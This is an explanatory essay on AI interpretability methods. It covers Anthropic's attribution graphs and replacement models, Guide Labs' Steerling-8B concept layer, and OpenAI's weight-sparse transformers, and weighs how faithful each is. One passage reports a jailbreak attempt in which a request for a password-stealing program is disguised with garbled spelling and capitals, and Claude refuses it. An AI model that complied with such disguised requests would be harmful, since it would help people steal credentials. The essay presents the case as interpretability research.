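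Researchers have tried three other approaches. Anthropic fits readable parts to a model it has already trained. Guide Labs trains a model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. OpenAI trains models with so few connections that people can trace some of them by hand.

### Readable substitutes for parts of a model

In each layer of a transformer language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built substitutes for the MLPs of two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model.

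The substitute consists of millions of features, few of which are active at any one time. One feature might be active on the word "digital", and another when the next word is likely to be a sport. People work out what a feature stands for by reading passages that activate it. If the MLP in layer $\ell$ outputs the numbers $y_\ell$ and the features produce $\hat y_\ell$, training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{penalty for active features}.$$

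This is distillation applied to every layer, and the penalty serves the same purpose as the penalty on extra rules in a rule list. The largest substitute for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and on average about 88 were active per token.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the features and leave attention unchanged. They call the result a replacement model, but use it only as a surrogate. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But because the original was right on every test prompt, the replacement model was wrong whenever the two disagreed. Its accuracy on this set was therefore also 50%, against 100% for the original.

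### Exact agreement on one prompt

Errors in one layer change what the next layer receives, so they can build up. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record how far the features' output is from each MLP's, and add the difference back as a constant:

$$\hat y_\ell + (y_\ell - \hat y_\ell) = y_\ell.$$

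They also copy some of the original's scaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine where each token gets information from. The corrected version then has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

The subtraction guarantees this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features give 7, the error term is 3. If the features were nonsense and gave −40, an error term of 50 would still bring the total to 10. The error terms are also valid for only one prompt, and calculating them for another requires running the original model again, so the copy can't replace it. The copy doesn't refute Rudin's dilemma, because its readable features still give the wrong output without the unreadable error terms.

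The researchers draw the calculation as an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one test, a user disguised a request for a password-stealing program with garbled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

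Copying the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but it did not show how Claude had identified that option as correct, because that step depended on attention.

### Testing the traced steps on the original

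The graphs are still useful as hypotheses, because researchers can test them by changing features inside the original model. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59, some paths computed the rough size of the answer and another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

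These experiments are much better evidence than matching outputs, but they are coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each layer after that.

Making a substitute model easier to read can also make it less faithful to the original. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a substitute with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through a long chain. The cross-layer version, whose features can write to all later layers, collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. This shorter account is much easier to follow, but if the original model contains the long chain, it is wrong about how the model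 works.

### Newer substitutes

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still reports that a full substitute matches the original model on about 50% of prompts. More recent work often measures the graphs instead. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence on the output that it traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for steps that the features explain.

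*CLT-Forge* (2026), a free software library for training these substitutes, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a method that lets the number of active features vary between layers. Its graphs scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, the best of the four designs it compared, but more than a third of the influence started at error terms. The two papers used different tests, so their scores don't show which method is better.

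Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens on sets of 50 prompts about one kind of task. Even at that rate, a 50-token answer would match throughout only about 52% of the time if mismatches were independent.

A method from another research group, OpenMOSS, adds readable attention parts to the MLP features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now offers graphs made with this method for Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, and calls the results "Complete Replacement Models". The attention parts could fill the gap in the multiple-choice example. "Complete" means only that the substitute covers both kinds of component, and it may still copy them imperfectly.

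*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks down a model's weights instead of its activity. It measures how much performance a substitute loses by finding the point in the original model's training when the original predicted text equally well. By this measure, an earlier method that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with 16 million features reduced the model to the performance it had reached with 10% of its training compute. The new method does better, though on a different model. The paper treats matching the original's behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's graphs.

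*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models can give matching answers for different reasons. It examines when an open language model can explain a closed one, comparing eleven models from four families on classification tasks. Pairs of models agreed much more on their predictions than on which parts of the input influenced them. This gap narrowed after accounting for the correct answer, and it reversed on cases that both models got right. None of these models was a student of another, so the result is a reason for caution when choosing a surrogate by its answers, but it doesn't measure how well features imitate MLPs.

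### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Guide Labs builds the explanation into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Unlike most language models, it works on blocks of 64 hidden tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs first had an AI model tag 44 million short passages of text, which produced about 14 million different tags. The company grouped these into more than 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label the training text with them. In a small study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested. The automatic names therefore seem to describe the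 concepts well, though this doesn't establish that Steerling uses each concept as its name suggests.

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a list of numbers $h$, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next token. Steerling splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself to cover what the named ones miss. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. Since a token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, the score splits in the same way. If $W_y$ contains the weights for token $y$, then

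$$\text{score}(y) = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

The first two terms split into one contribution per concept, with at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. Suppose Steerling is writing to a patient and gives the word "appointment" a score of 8. Named concepts might contribute 3 points (2.2 from "medical scheduling"), unnamed concepts 4 and the residual 1. Removing "medical scheduling" and keeping everything else fixed would lower the score by exactly 2.2.

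### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876, which rose to 0.893 after they trained the model to follow instructions. Concept contribution is the share of the score that comes from all concepts, named and unnamed. In the example above it would be 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only 3 of the 8 points. Someone has to study an unnamed concept after training to find out what it stands for, much as Anthropic's researchers do with their features.

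The measure also ignores plus and minus signs. If the named concepts add 5 points, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 9/10, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

The split is exact because the residual is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, and Anthropic's corrected copy is exact for the same reason. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if all the concepts were wrong, so the exact sum can't show that the model reasons with the named concepts. The equations also imply that, unless someone edits a concept or removes the residual, the finished model gives each token the same score as it would if $h$ went straight to the output.

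The better evidence comes from how Guide Labs trained the model. Training penalised wrong concept labels and often replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones. It also dropped parts of the residual at random, so the model had to learn to predict well without relying on it. Guide Labs did not remove the residual entirely, because in a trial the loss of capability was too large. Anthropic's features, by contrast, had no effect on how Claude learned.

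Another test is whether pushing a concept changes what Steerling writes. After the main training, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them, even though the split was already exact. A second, shorter stage of training included teaching the model to respond to these pushes. Over that stage, on a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for how clearly a chosen concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Pushing a concept now usually has an effect, but the response is partly a skill the model learned separately.

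### The cost in performance

The table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling and the models Madsen and colleagues compare it with, before and after instruction training. The averages in the two columns come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
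| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That is about right for the first column, where the peers average 57.8, but in the second column Steerling is 26% below their average of 45.4. The peers are all small models from earlier years, and none is close to the 2026 frontier, so matching them would not show that a readable model can do what the best black boxes do.

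The table also can't show how much the concept layer itself worsens performance, since the models differ in their data, design and training. To measure this, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the layer, using amounts of computing power that ranged over three orders of magnitude. They compared how well the models predicted text, not their benchmark scores, and report that the layer increased prediction error (measured as loss) by a small amount that did not grow with scale. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

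This is encouraging, but the smallest models make the trend hard to interpret. The concept list is the same size for every model, so the concept layer takes up 4% of Steerling's parameters but about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the smallest readable models perform worse than they should have. Because this handicap shrinks as models grow, it could hide a slow rise in the performance lost to the concept layer. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer would be a more direct test.

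Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has built a product, Clarity, around Steerling. It has released the models, so other researchers can check its claims.

### Whether Steerling is inherently interpretable

Guide Labs calls Steerling inherently interpretable but defines the term more narrowly than Rudin does. Rudin requires that people be able to follow how the model computes its predictions. Madsen and colleagues require only that certain explanations, such as the list of concept contributions, correctly predict the effect of changing the model and have accurate names. They "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

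By Rudin's standard, only the last step of Steerling is readable. An ordinary transformer turns the text into $h$ and determines which concepts are present, so the opaque part comes first, as it does in AsymMirai. Suppose Nadia's bank used Steerling to read a letter about her finances and answer "approve" or "refuse". The bank could report that the concept "missed payments" added 2 points to the score for "refuse". If she had never missed a payment, she would want to know why the network had found that concept in her letter, but the bank couldn't tell her that from the concept list.

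A concept's name can also omit some of the information the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculation would correctly show how much the concept affected the output, but the reader would misunderstand what had affected it. Madsen and colleagues train the model to keep concepts close to their labels, but an AI judge that compared concepts' names with the words they promote gave an average score of only 3.77 out of 5.

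Steerling has one clear advantage over ordinary models when an explanation relies on deleting words from the input. Ordinary models never learn what a missing word means, so they may react oddly to one, as Mirai may have done with mirrored breasts. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so an input with a hidden word resembles its training data. This makes it easier to test which words in Nadia's letter mattered, but not what the network did with them.

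Madsen and colleagues also argue that a fixed list of concepts helps when equally good models reach their answers in different ways. Every model they train has the same named concepts, so people can at least compare explanations. Two such models could still use different concepts from the list to reach the same answer, or rely on different unnamed concepts.

### Transformers with very few connections

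Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight means there is no connection, so each part of the network can affect only a few others.

To see whether this made the models readable, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit also badly damaged performance on the task.

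The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, and people can follow all of it:

1. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A circuit for nested lists in Python was less tidy but let the researchers make a useful prediction. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to omit the second bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers probably could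 not have predicted this from a list of matching outputs.

This is closer to Rudin's idea of interpretability than Steerling is, because people can read the calculation itself, at least for these tasks. But Gao and colleagues fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts of the network that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for the approach, since it found people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model.

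A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way. Steerling's concept layer needs little extra computing power because it leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged.

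### Sparse models as stand-ins

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at every stage. In part of the training, one model starts processing the text, a bridge translates its internal values, and the other model finishes. The sparse model learns to make these mixed runs give the same predictions as the ordinary model. This is stricter than matching only the final outputs, because the two models' intermediate values must also correspond.

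In one test, the researchers gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the value that recorded the type of mark, then carried the change across a bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon.

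These tests suggest that the ordinary model stores the same piece of information in a form the bridge can detect, but they don't show that it uses the same circuit from start to finish. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and two successful edits in a four-layer model fall far short of showing that a sparse model could stand in for a frontier model. A sparse model is also an unlikely replacement because it needs at least 100 times as much compute for the same ability.

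Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse surrogate to match a large model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would save computing power, but the surrogate's fidelity would be known only for those cases. The researchers also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a perfect sparse copy would be too complicated to read.
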